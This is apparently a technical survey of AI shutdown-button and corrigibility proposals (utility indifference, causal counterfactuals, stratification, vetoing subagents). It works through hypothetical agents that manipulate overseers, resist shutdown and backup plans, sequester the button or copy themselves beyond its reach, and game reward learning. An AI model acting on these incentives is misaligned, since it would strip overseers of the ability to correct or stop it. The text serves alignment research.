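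When the distribution of alternatives has no further restrictions, the smallest-displacement rule of Liu and colleagues moves each actual background to its nearest admissible neighbour. In the runaway project example, *w* is therefore either 0 or 1, unless the two alternatives are exactly tied. Whether the agent is honest then depends on which change is smaller under the designer's measure of distance. Rescaling that measure slightly could make an honest agent manipulative, even if the overseer and the project stayed the same.

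The same dependence appears in the three-variable model, where the increase in Y can come from X or from Y's own background term. X corresponds to the project, because it affects the outcome Z directly as well as through Y. Y's own term corresponds to the overseer's mood. In the formula for the expected value of Z, 3 + *r*/(1 + *r*), *r* is larger when X can vary more freely. The fraction is the share of the change that X supplies, so it plays the part of *w*:

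- If *r* = 1/9, X supplies a tenth of the change and Z is 3.1.
- If *r* = 1/2, X supplies a third and Z is about 3.33.
- If *r* = 4, X supplies four fifths and Z is 3.8.

The equations and observations are the same each time. If the runaway project had the same shares, the agent would switch to manipulation when *r* rose above 1/2.

Peña regards this kind of dependence as an advantage because an analyst can compare the effects of several policies before choosing one. That seems right for a company deciding between childcare and home-office subsidies. But with an indifference scheme, nobody will change the project or the overseer's mood after the fact. The conditional affects only the agent's reward, and no future policy would make one value of *w* correct. The designer can set *w* to 0, but the scheme then gives the agent the same reward as an interventional counterfactual would.

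With a latent edit, nobody sets *w* at all, so researchers would have to measure it in the network.

Even *w* = 0 is safe only because a lenient mood has no other effects in this model. Suppose a lenient overseer also gave runaway projects extra resources, which raised their value to 12. Backtracking to the lenient mood would then credit the agent with 12 for a stopped project, and honesty would be worth 2 + 6 = 8. The actual runaway project was worth only 10, so the agent would gain 2 units from each stop and have a reason to provoke one.

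### Imagining a stop that did not happen

Computing some objectives also requires the value a shutdown would have on days when none happens. Suppose stopping a runaway project lowers shutdown utility by 4 units because it leaves dangerous machinery half built, while stopping a modest project doesn't lower it.

Conditioning on a stop gives −4, because the overseer stops only runaway projects. The agent can raise this to 0 by getting the overseer to stop modest projects instead. Runaway projects are still just as dangerous to stop, but they no longer enter the average. Under do(stop), the value is (0.5 × −4) + (0.5 × 0) = −2. It stays at −2 whichever projects the overseer prefers to stop.

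In the compensation scheme of Soares and colleagues, the shutdown terms cancel, so this difference has no effect on the agent's first action. It does change which action ranks higher under an objective that adds the two utilities with equal weights. With conditioning in both directions, honesty scores 4 − 4 = 0, while giving up 1 unit of normal utility to reverse the overseer's policy scores 9 + 0 = 9. With do-interventions in both directions, honesty scores 7 − 2 = 5 and reversing the policy scores 6 − 2 = 4.

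The do-intervention still gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown. If the agent could install a brake that reduced the loss from stopping a runaway project from 4 to 1, the value under do(stop) would rise from −2 to −0.5. Under conditioning, the agent would gain 3 units by installing the brake but 4 by redirecting the overseer. If it could do only one and both took equal effort, it would redirect the overseer and leave the machinery dangerous.

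Backtracking has fewer possible answers when the imagined change is from no stop to a stop. On a day with a modest project and no stop, only a background with a runaway project and a strict overseer could have produced a stop, so every backtracking conditional that allows this background gives −4. An interventional counterfactual on the same day gives 0, because the project is still modest. If the agent has already manipulated the overseer, no background produces a stop, so conditioning and backtracking have no answer, while do(stop) still gives −2.

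### What the imagined event must leave out

In this example, the overseer stops projects because they are runaway. If we condition on "no stop", the project was probably not runaway, and backtracking supports the same inference to the extent that *w* is above 0. Since the agent can change how the overseer responds to runaway projects, it can change what can be inferred from "no stop" and therefore how much reward it gets. The agent's influence over the overseer does not affect its reward only if the imagined event carries no information about the overseer's reasons.

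This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The average under do(no stop) meets it, yet the agent still manipulates when the scheme gives that average as compensation only after a stop. The actual stop showed that the project was runaway, but this compensation doesn't take that into account. The compensation has to be calculated using that information, without treating the imagined absence of a stop as evidence about the project.

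Armstrong and O'Rourke build similar requirements into what they call a *causal counterfactual* reward. It replaces an event that the agent can influence with auxiliary events that the agent can't, each of which must be statistically independent of the reward it switches on. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without. It also loses a point if a human checks someone's age and finds that the robot got the wristband wrong, but humans check only 1% of people. So the robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks.

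Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by counting drinks only for the people in the random 1%, and scoring those drinks by the age the human finds on the ID. The robot can't influence who gets checked or how old they are, so extra wristbands no longer raise its score, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. In the runaway example, a random fault that sometimes blocked the overseer's stop could work similarly. The fault would be equally likely for modest and runaway projects, so it would be no evidence of which kind the agent had started.

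These methods remove only the motive that comes from the stop itself. Suppose the overseer inspects every project before deciding, and the agent loses 1.5 units to the delay. An interventional counterfactual compensates the agent for the stop but not for the inspection, so honesty is worth 5.5. If 1 unit of persuasion ended both the stops and the inspections, manipulation would be worth 6. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related failure. If the reward for shutting down equals what the agent would expect on reaching the state where the button is pressed, the agent may still prefer to avoid such states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

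Carey and Everitt give a case in which do-interventions on the whole objective also fail. Their overseer wants a shutdown half of the time and asks for one exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they may not ask. Both conditioning and do-interventions lead the agent to manipulate the overseer and then obey whatever instruction it receives. Under the do-intervention, the agent manipulates because doing so directly increases its normal utility, not to change the instruction, which the intervention fixes. The human's average utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

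The runaway example avoids this because manipulation loses the agent 1 unit, which is the only reason honesty scores higher under do. If the conversation that disarmed the overseer also gained the agent 2 units, as it might for a chatbot rewarded for long conversations, the agent would choose to have that conversation. Carey and Everitt's positive result for this method therefore assumes that the agent's best policy leaves the overseer "vigilant", meaning that the overseer still asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.

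## A shutdown with no cause in the world

In the runaway-project example, the agent stayed honest when its whole objective assumed do(no stop). Several proposals for safe shutdown work this way. The agent plans for a shutdown that nothing in the world causes, and for a day when no shutdown happens even though nothing prevents it. It therefore can't influence the imagined event, and the event gives it no evidence about the project or the overseer. However, the overseer in the imagined world has the same wishes as before and may act on them.

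### A three-sided die

The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor (2016), constructs such an event using a three-sided die. Two sides, *a* and *b*, each come up with a very small probability ε, and the third is blank. If the die shows *a*, an invisible mechanism stops the shutdown button from going down. If it shows *b*, a mechanism pushes the button down by itself. If it shows the blank side, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button is down, but not the die.

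The utility function ignores everything that happens under the blank side:

*U* = *q* × *U*_N, if the die shows *a*

*U* = (1 − *q*) × *U*_S, if the die shows *b*

*U* = 0, if the die shows the blank side

Here *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The agent's expected utility is then

ε × (*q* × E[*U*_N | do(no press)] + (1 − *q*) × E[*U*_S | do(press)])

This formula contains do-interventions because nothing in the world affects the die. Learning that it shows *a* gives no information about the overseer's mood, the state of the project or the agent's own plans. When it shows *a*, the only difference is that the button stays up whatever anyone does to it, so conditioning on the die has the same effect as cutting the button off from its causes.

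Almost every real press happens when the die lands on its blank side, where the agent scores 0 whatever it does. The agent still obeys, because it can't distinguish an ordinary press from one the die caused. Only a press caused by the die affects its score, so when it sees the button down, it does whatever is best for shutdown utility. If it could see that the die had landed blank, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

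Before the agent sees the button, it maximises a weighted average of the two utilities. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which utility to pursue. The weight *q* on normal utility determines how much of that utility the agent will give up to prepare for a shutdown. In the runaway example, the brake raised the value under do(stop) from −2 to −0.5. With *q* at 0.5, the agent would install the brake if doing so reduced normal utility by less than 1.5 units. With *q* at 0.9, it would give up only about 0.17 units. As *q* approaches 1, it stops preparing, like the agent of Soares and colleagues.

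The agent has no reason to press or guard the button, because pushing on it has no effect in the worlds that count. Likewise, the mechanical arm in the coin example would push without success under *a* and make no difference under *b*.

### Bad bets, and an overseer who fights back

Taylor found two problems with this design. The first is that the agent bets as if the button's position didn't depend on anyone's intention to press it. Suppose a trader offers it a bet that pays 1 unit if the overseer pushes the button and it stays up, and costs 1,000 units if the overseer pushes it and it goes down. If the overseer pushes, the agent will almost certainly lose, because a working button goes down. But normal utility counts only in worlds where the button stays up, and in those worlds the agent can't lose the bet. It therefore accepts if shutdown utility puts no value on money.

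The other problem is more dangerous. An overseer who pushes a shutdown button and finds that it doesn't work will probably try something else, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The agent's normal utility counts only in worlds where the button fails, and in some of those the overseer has just tried to use it. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the bombing, for instance by psychologically manipulating people beforehand.

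The runaway-project example shows how strong this motive is. The overseer wants to stop runaway projects, which are half of the total, and the agent can spend 1 unit on talking them out of it. Now suppose that an overseer whose stop fails fights back, and that this lowers the value of the project by *r*. Under do(no stop), the two options are worth

Be honest: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × (10 − *r*)) = 7 − *r*/2

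Manipulate: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 6

The agent manipulates when *r* is greater than 2. If the overseer would destroy the project completely, *r* is 10 and honesty is worth 2, so the agent manipulates.

More generally, if the overseer wants to stop a fraction *p* of projects and manipulation takes *m* units, the threshold is *r* = *m*/*p*. With *m* = 1, an overseer who wanted to stop only one project in ten could do up to 10 units of damage before the agent had a reason to manipulate them. So the motive is stronger against an overseer who intervenes often and has an effective backup plan, which is the kind of overseer a designer would want.

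Using an interventional counterfactual to set the compensation gives the same threshold. In that scheme the real stop works, so nobody fights. But the compensation is the value of an imagined future in which the overseer tried to stop the project and failed, and the fight in that future lowers its value from 10 to 10 − *r*. Honesty is therefore worth 2 + (10 − *r*)/2, which is again 7 − *r*/2.

The do-intervention changes the button but leaves the overseer's decision as it was, so the agent has to plan for an overseer who wants a shutdown and can't get one. This fault is different from managing the news, because the imagined absence of a stop still provides no evidence about the project. Some other proposals change the overseer's decision as well as the button.

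Similar trouble can arise in the half of the objective that assumes the button is pressed. If the button goes down for no reason while the overseer is happy with the agent, the overseer will probably try to switch the agent back on. If shutdown utility rewards staying off, the agent has a reason to prevent this.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejected the idea as brittle and unrealistic. That instruction would also mean giving up the backup plan just when the main safeguard had failed. Making ε smaller doesn't help either, because the agent ignores the blank side however likely it is. Taylor traced both problems to this, and was unsure whether any indifference scheme could avoid it.

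### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the same two do-interventions but doesn't add the utilities together. The agent consists of two subagents. The normal subagent maximises normal utility given do(unpressed), and the shutdown subagent maximises shutdown utility given do(pressed). Both also use whatever the agent has observed. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action. The subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts.

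The setting is essentially the one Soares and colleagues used. Wentworth and Lorell want an agent that responds to the shutdown button without manipulating it, and they want every agent it builds to meet the same requirements, including this one. They make three informal claims.

The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The normal subagent is sure that the button will stay up, so it promises to follow the shutdown subagent's preferences if the button goes down. The shutdown subagent is equally sure that the button will go down, so it makes the opposite promise. Once the agent sees the button's state, the subagent that was right takes full control.

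The second claim is that both subagents must expect the action before the button to be at least as good as the default, so the agent has to keep its options open. Building a new agent that pursues normal utility and resists shutdown would presumably be worse than the default for shutdown utility, so the shutdown subagent would veto it. A weighted sum gives no such protection, because an agent that weights the two utilities equally would give up 3 units of shutdown utility to gain 10 of normal utility. Under the veto, an agent could make that trade only if something else made up for the 3 units.

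The third claim is that the agent won't manipulate the button, since both subagents act as though nothing in the world could affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this claim, and mention bets with outside agents as a possible problem.

The veto can block useful work. If the default is to do nothing, that may already satisfy the shutdown utility, and the shutdown subagent would then veto everything else. The shutdown utility must therefore rank some other actions above doing nothing. One commenter describes an investment that loses 1 unit now and gains 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent treats it as certain that the agent will shut down before the gains arrive, so it counts only the loss and vetoes a project that the overseer would probably want. The reply is that the two subagents have different utility functions, so an investment that loses normal utility needn't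 lose any shutdown utility. That answers the example as stated, but the designer still has to find a shutdown utility that doesn't lead the subagent to veto useful work.

The veto also seems unlikely to solve Taylor's resistance problem. In the runaway example, the shutdown subagent expects a stop whatever the agent says to the overseer, so the subagent's expected utility stays at −2 if the agent manipulates the overseer. The subagent therefore has no reason to veto manipulation unless the shutdown utility also counts it as a harm. The normal subagent still gains from manipulation when *r* is greater than 2.

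### Where the intervention lands

Wentworth and Lorell list several problems they don't try to solve. One is how to ensure that the subagents' idea of a pressed button matches the overseer's and keeps matching as they learn more. Another is whether the counterfactual on the button's state changes what the designer intended it to change. This is hard to check in a trained network, which may have no separate variable for the button.

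An exchange in the comments shows how much the exact target matters. A commenter points out that the agent may be certain about the button but uncertain about the signal that reports the button's state, and so may want to tamper with that signal. The reply is that both subagents want the signal to be accurate, because each is sure that the button will end up in its favour and so would lose control of the agent only through a false reading.

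If the do-intervention applies instead to the signal, one link away in the causal chain, both subagents assume that the signal will arrive whether or not anything transmits it. According to the same commenter, an agent that copied itself to other machines would then have no reason to copy the part that carries the signal, so the copies would keep running even if the overseer pressed the button.

### Bets and a lottery

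The comments raise Taylor's problem of bad bets again. The agent would bet heavily that the button is independent of the overseer's hand, and could lose money to anyone who knew the two were linked. The reply concedes the point but doesn't treat it as fatal, since agents that accept correction may have to be inefficient in some ways.

The reply also suggests a fix, which is to add a third subagent that uses the ordinary world model and cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting market. Its bets would bring the agent's probabilities back towards reality. But the reply leaves open whether this trader would give the agent a new reason to influence the button. The concern is reasonable, because a trader that has bet on the button being pressed gains if it is pressed.

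Another commenter argues that both subagents could benefit from manipulating the button. In the commenter's example, someone has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips. If the agent wins, it gets many paperclips and becomes harder to shut down, which is good for the normal subagent and bad for the shutdown subagent. The commenter reduces this to three equally likely scenarios. In A, the overseer presses the button, and in B, nobody does. Both subagents have a utility of 0 in each of these scenarios. In C, the agent wins the lottery and controls the button, and the normal subagent's utility is 6 while the shutdown subagent's is −6.

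If the subagents plan to leave the button unpressed in C, the normal subagent's average over unpressed worlds is (0 + 6)/2 = 3, compared with 0 if they plan to press it. The shutdown subagent's average over pressed worlds is 0, compared with (0 − 6)/2 = −3. Both gain 3 units by agreeing to leave the button unpressed after a win. The shutdown subagent gains because the plan removes its worst scenario from the average.

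This calculation uses conditioning, but the proposal uses do-interventions. Under a do-intervention, each subagent averages over all three scenarios, whatever the plan for the button is in each.

| Plan if the agent wins | Normal subagent, conditioning | Shutdown subagent, conditioning | Normal subagent, do | Shutdown subagent, do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

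The reply makes this point in words, stating that from the subagents' perspective there is no scenario in which the agent controls the button. The critic accepted this. The lottery objection is the coin-and-arm example with two utilities instead of one, and the do-intervention deals with it in the same way.

The critic then raised a different objection, which is harder to answer. The subagents have bet everything on the state of the button, so they care a great deal about reading it correctly. They don't care whether a human can reach it, since they expect it to move or stay put without any cause in the world. People near the button might interfere with the reading by cutting a wire or blocking a camera. Both subagents would therefore prefer to lock the button in a vault, surrounded by sensors, where no human could press it.

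Wentworth and Lorell concede much of this. They say the proposal isn't meant to make the agent maintain the button or protect the people who operate it. If an action killed the operators as a side effect, the agent wouldn't particularly care. Another commenter asks whether the shutdown subagent would let the agent remove the button, and the reply is that the subagent would not object.

### Ignoring the hand that reaches for the button

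An agent that treats the button as magical also learns nothing about it from ordinary evidence. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a post that formalises an idea of the researcher Chris Olah, describes the general form of this objective. For instance, an agent might maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect its actions have through the code that computes the reward, so it would have no incentive to rewrite that code. With a shutdown button as the channel, the agent ignores its own effects on whether the button is pressed, but it can also end up ignoring signs that a press is coming.

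Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The overseer presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and any other combination is worth 0. The best policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which earns 2.5 on average.

An agent that sets the button with a do-intervention, giving each state equal weight, ignores the link between the coin and the button. It values a paperclip at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a staple at 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it always makes paperclips. It earns 3 on heads and nothing on tails, or 1.5 on average, even though it correctly predicted each time what the overseer would do.

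The agent should still be able to anticipate the decision to press the button, even though the coin matters only through the button and the designer told the agent to ignore effects through it. Anticipating a decision is different from trying to influence it. If people start walking towards the button because the agent has been making far too many paperclips, a well-designed agent would notice and begin to shut down safely.

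In the runaway example, suppose the agent sees the overseer reach for the control while dangerous machinery is half built. The chance of a stop is now 99%. The agent can fit a brake that would reduce the damage from 4 units to 1 if there is a stop, but lower normal utility by 4 units if the project continues. At the realistic 99%, the brake saves an expected 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 units and loses 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. With equal weights on do(stop) and do(no stop), it saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and loses 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the agent doesn't fit it.

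The designer could let the weights change with the evidence, so that the agent prepares more as a shutdown becomes more likely. But the agent can influence that evidence. If it expects to score better under normal utility, it has a reason to keep the overseer from reaching for the control. It might also have a reason to change its own design in advance so that its weights stay fixed. Making an agent react to the signs of a shutdown without giving it a reason to influence them is an open problem.

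### No motive to manipulate, or a motive not to

Carey and Everitt study the general method, which they call *causal indifference*, in a model where the agent acts, the human requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises

E[*U*_N | do(no request)] + E[*U*_S | do(request)]

They describe this as a kind of *path-specific objective*, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores them along others. Here the agent gets no credit for the effects its first action has through the request. It still gets credit for everything else the action does, including whether it leaves the agent able to shut down.

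The objective removes an *instrumental control incentive* (Carey 2024, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*). An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected utility by influencing that variable. Because the objective sets the request from outside, changing the real request can't raise the agent's score.

Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent always shuts down on request, leaves the human vigilant, and can be shut down without harm on average if its shutdown utility subtracts a large enough penalty whenever it fails to shut down. The proof requires that at least one policy always obeys. This is much weaker than the requirement in Soares and colleagues' scheme, where every first action that is best for normal utility must leave obedience possible. An agent with causal indifference has a reason to choose a first action that preserves its ability to shut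 down, so it avoids building other agents that won't stop.

The proof also assumes that every optimal policy leaves the human vigilant and the shutdown harmless. The proof depends mainly on this assumption, which fails in Carey and Everitt's example of the human who wants a shutdown half the time.

In that example, half of the manipulated humans who want a shutdown fail to ask for one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for running when the human lets it continue, a penalty for running after a request to stop, and a bonus γ for manipulating the human. Under causal indifference, its maximum score is 1 without manipulation and 1 + γ with it, so it manipulates the human whenever γ is positive.

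The human's reported average utility of −1/4 follows if a running agent is worth 1 to a human who wants it to continue and −3 to one who doesn't:

Manipulated human: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × −3) = −1/4

Human left alone: (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 1/2

The three terms in the first line are for humans who want the agent to continue, those who ask for a shutdown and get one, and those who want a shutdown but fail to ask. A bonus of 0.001 would be enough to make the agent choose the first line over the second.

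The formulas printed with the example, which Carey reprints, don't give this result. They set the human's utility from a running agent at 3*l* − 4, where *l* is 1 if the human wants it to continue and 0 otherwise. Even a human who wants the agent to continue would lose 1 unit, and the average for the manipulated humans described above would be −3/2. The printed rule for the request also makes a manipulated human more accurate than a human with an honest agent. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the utility formula, and "and" and "or" in the request rule, restores the behaviour the text describes and the average of −1/4.

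The agent in this example has no instrumental control incentive over the request, since the bonus comes from the act itself. Carey uses *impact incentive* for the broader tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. Causal indifference removes the motive to control the request, but an action that benefits the agent for some other reason can still change it. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell describe an agent that doesn't want to disable the button but would scrap it for a slight gain.

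The forum discussion *counterfactual control incentives* gives a milder example, in which a recommender system chooses posts for a user. Showing panda posts would change the user's tastes and lead to the most clicks in the long run. A system that ignores its effect on the user's opinion shows cat posts instead, so it no longer chooses posts in order to change that opinion. But the posts it shows may still influence the user's opinion, and nothing in the objective prevents this or steers it in a good direction.

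Taylor's resistance problem has a different source. There the agent does have a motive to change the overseer, which is to prevent what the overseer would do after a failed stop. A path-specific objective that removes the path through the button leaves the path through the overseer's reaction in place. Carey and Everitt's example includes no later human reaction, so the problem can't arise in it.

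To give the agent a motive not to manipulate, Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward under explicit constraints. The agent may consider only policies under which it always shuts down on request, the human is certain to remain vigilant, and a shutdown does no harm on average. Such an agent would turn down the bonus γ, however large. But vigilance and harm both depend on what the human really values, and a designer who could specify those values could have the agent maximise them directly, with much less need for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the constraints, for instance by training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans or by using interpretability tools to detect lies. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires the human to remain vigilant with probability one.

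## Changing the overseer's choice along with the shutdown

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, objects to indifference schemes in which the agent imagines people trying and failing to change its utility. Armstrong would rather have the agent compare worlds where people choose one utility with worlds where they choose another. A forum post, *Stop button*, proposes a do-intervention on whether people want to press the button. Either change should remove Taylor's problem of resistance, because the imagined overseer no longer wants a shutdown that doesn't happen.

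### The lottery ticket

Armstrong's example shows why the direct version of this idea fails. The overseer will later choose, with even odds, which of two utilities an agent will pursue, *u* or *v*. The agent holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ticket loses, *u* is worth 0 and *v* is worth 0.5. If it wins, the agent can spend the money to raise the chosen utility to 1. The agent's expected utility is therefore 0.1 if the overseer chooses *u* and 0.55 if the overseer chooses *v*, which averages 0.325. The agent could also force the decision, and without an indifference scheme it would force *v*.

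Suppose a scheme compensates the agent so that a choice of *v* is worth exactly as much to it as a choice of *u*. The agent can then arrange for the overseer to choose *u* if and only if the ticket wins. Now *u* equals 1 whenever the overseer chooses it, so the scheme also gives the agent 1 when the overseer chooses *v*. The agent's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 1, although the ticket is no more likely to win.

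A more symmetric scheme scores the agent as if the odds of the two choices had stayed even. The same trick then yields (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, compared with 0.325 for doing nothing. Armstrong calls this kind of device an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. The fault is the same as with the arm that presses on tails, except that here the agent ties the overseer's choice, instead of the button, to the news.

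After the trick, the overseer chooses *u* one time in ten, and *u* is worth 1 when chosen and *v* is worth 0.5. This outcome isn't objectionable in itself, because an agent could also reach it by raising *u* to 1 while the chance of *u* fell to one in ten for unrelated reasons. That agent would deserve credit for the improvement and should be indifferent to the change in odds. To separate the two cases, Armstrong traces where each part of the probability came from.

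### Following each outcome from the default

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, an earlier version of Armstrong's post, starts from a default action, usually doing nothing. It sorts the outcomes of that action into groups, or strata, within which *u* and *v* are each constant. For each group, it records the chance that the overseer chooses *u*. It then works out what each group would become if the agent took another action, and scores the new values of *u* and *v* using the old chance.

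The trick doesn't change the values in two of the lottery's three groups. In the third, where the ticket wins and the overseer would have chosen *v*, the agent now spends the money on *u*.

| Outcome under the default | Probability | Recorded chance of *u* | Values of (*u*, *v*) under the default | Values of (*u*, *v*) under the trick | Contribution, default | Contribution, trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
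| Ticket loses | 0.9 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Ticket wins, overseer chooses *u* | 0.05 | 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ticket wins, overseer chooses *v* | 0.05 | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

The agent therefore leaves the overseer alone. The trick makes the overseer choose *v* whenever the ticket loses, but the score for that group still gives *u* and *v* equal weight, so the agent gains nothing. An action that really raised *u* to 1 would score 0.75, and the agent would take it. (The formula printed in the post subtracts the *v* term, but the method only works if the term is added, as it is in the worked example.)

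The 2017 version replaces the groups with a causal model, and works like this:

1. Suppose that the agent takes the default action and the overseer chooses *u*. Work out what this implies about everything that the agent's action can't affect.
2. Keep those facts, put in the action the agent is considering, and calculate the expected value of *u*.
3. Do the same for *v*.
4. Average the two results, weighting each by the chance of that choice under the default.

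Conditioning on the overseer's choice caused the earlier problem, but it is harmless in steps 1 and 3 because they use the choice the overseer would make under the default action. The agent's actual action can't change how that choice relates to the lottery.

*Simplified explanation of stratification* uses the example of a sheet of paper on which people have written the utility they want, and which the agent will read in an hour. An agent that maximises whatever is on the paper in an hour has a reason to overwrite it with something easier. Under stratification, the agent maximises what would have been on the paper if the agent had done nothing, so it gains nothing by forging the paper. Forgery may even make things worse, since the agent might later follow the forged text.

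As with the rewired button, keeping the overall odds the same would not be enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) includes a chess example in which a coin decides which side the agent plays. The agent arranges beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, not on the agent's actions. They also give a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

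### What the default leaves out

The remedy needs a default action and a causal model accurate enough to show what that action would have led to. It also assumes that every variable between the agent's action and the overseer's choice is determined by its inputs, with all randomness in background variables. Otherwise there is no fact about what the overseer would have chosen.

Even then, the method doesn't settle every case. In *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, Armstrong imagines two events, each with a probability of one half. One determines which of two utilities the overseer chooses, and the other determines which utility is worth 1 and which is worth 0. By default, the overseer always chooses the worthless one. The agent can reverse the link between the events so that the overseer always chooses the valuable one. This action scores 1 if we hold the overseer's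 choice fixed and let the values change, but 0 if we hold the values fixed and let the choice change. The statistics are identical in both readings, and only the causal assumptions determine whether the action helps the overseer or changes their mind. Armstrong finds the agent's behaviour sensible in the first reading, though not what the scheme was meant to produce.

A more serious problem arises when the overseer changes their mind because of something the agent did. In a comment on the 2017 post, Taylor points out that people would hardly ever shut down an agent that did nothing, so if doing nothing is the default, shutdown utility has almost no effect on the calculation. Taylor's version of the agent tries to find out whether people are "patient" or "impatient", where only impatient people would shut down an idle agent. It shuts down if they are impatient, and otherwise may ignore the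 shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed with this description.

The runaway-project example gives very different results under two defaults. The first default is to start the project and leave the overseer alone. The overseer would then stop runaway projects, so shutdown utility counts on those days and normal utility on the others. With shutdown utility at 0, honesty is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, while manipulation is worth at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent is therefore honest, and it gains nothing by getting the overseer to stop modest projects instead.

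If the default is to start no projects, the overseer has nothing to stop, so normal utility counts every day. Honesty is still worth 2, because a real stop ends half of the projects, but manipulation is worth 6. The agent therefore behaves as if it had no indifference scheme. A designer has to choose a default active enough to give the overseer something to react to. Even then, the agent will ignore reactions to anything it does beyond that default.

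*Simplified explanation of stratification* considers whether the model could separate people's lasting character from their reactions to the agent. The agent could then predict what such people would have wanted under the default, but it couldn't accept correction for what it actually did. Armstrong suspects the difficulty is fundamental, since a causal graph probably can't distinguish between people learning from an agent and being manipulated by it. The agent also has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism people use to choose, as long as it can learn what they would have chosen.

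### An intervention on the wish to press

The objective in *Stop button* keeps a role for what people want now. It is

*U* = *B*_s + *V*_f

*V* is the normal utility. *B* is a simple shutdown utility, high if the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, perhaps within a minute. The subscript *s* means a human tries to press the button, and *f* means no human does. To calculate these terms, the agent needs a causal model with a separate variable for "a human wants to press the button". It simulates the future twice, holding that variable fixed throughout each simulation.

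According to this argument, the agent will leave the button alone because it has little to gain from the obvious ways of interfering. Blocking the button would lower *B*_s and add almost nothing to *V*_f, where nobody tries to press it. If the agent pressed the button itself, it would lose *V*_f and gain little, because people who want to press it can do so without help. Manipulating people would change neither term, since both hold what people want fixed.

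The post lists several flaws. Someone who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely and press it for them. The agent has no reason to connect its other machines to the button, so it could stop when asked while its drones go on to kill everyone, and this outcome would score high on both terms. The agent may also keep people alive in terrible conditions, because dead people can't show that they want a shutdown. The prospect of a shutdown doesn't make the agent behave better either, because it treats people's wish to stop it as unrelated to its conduct.

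### Wishes with causes and wishes without

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, objected in the comments with a two-day example. On Monday, the agent's prospects look poor and it would benefit from being shut down. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because a wish for shutdown doesn't count if the agent caused it. On Tuesday, the agent starts building a device to kill everyone, and people run for the button. Their wish also has an ordinary cause, the device, so if only wishes imposed from outside count, the agent can disregard it and lock the doors.

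The post's author replied that supposing something already true changes nothing. On Tuesday people do want to press, so *B*_s is the chance that they succeed, and locking the doors lowers it. On Monday, frightening people does not raise *B*_s, because it is already calculated as if they wanted to press. This seems a good answer for an agent that calculates the objective directly. But the author planned to train a neural network on simulated episodes, teaching it to raise *B* in those where people want a shutdown and *V* in the rest, and most of the dispute was about what such a network would learn.

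Soares argued that the agent would learn to find out which kind of episode it was in, and that a quick test might be to frighten people and watch whether they reached for the button. The author agreed that the agent would have an incentive to find out, but not that fear would help, since nothing the agent does in these episodes changes what people want. People who want to press a button within reach will reveal this anyway. Soares thought fear might still make them reveal it sooner.

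The other difficulty is that real people may want a shutdown because of what the agent does, whereas in training that wish never depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that understood physics and psychology well would notice the difference, conclude that training was over, and find that its objective referred to an outside force that wasn't there. The author expected the network to learn an exception instead, treating this one wish as independent of its behaviour because it was independent in all the training data. An agent that shuts down as soon as people want it to also has little time to learn otherwise.

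Soares eventually restated the proposal as an agent that is certain people's desire for a shutdown follows a random path it can't affect. The agent pursues *B* if the desire ever crosses a threshold and *V* if it doesn't. Soares counted this as progress, because such an agent sees no benefit in deceiving people about its aims. But it would still lose money to anyone who offered a bet on how people would react to frightening behaviour. For example, if someone offers it $100,000 to do something very unsafe and not get shut down, it accepts because it believes the unsafe act won't make a shutdown more likely. Taylor's problem of bad bets therefore remains, but the bets now concern whether people want a shutdown instead of whether the button is pressed.

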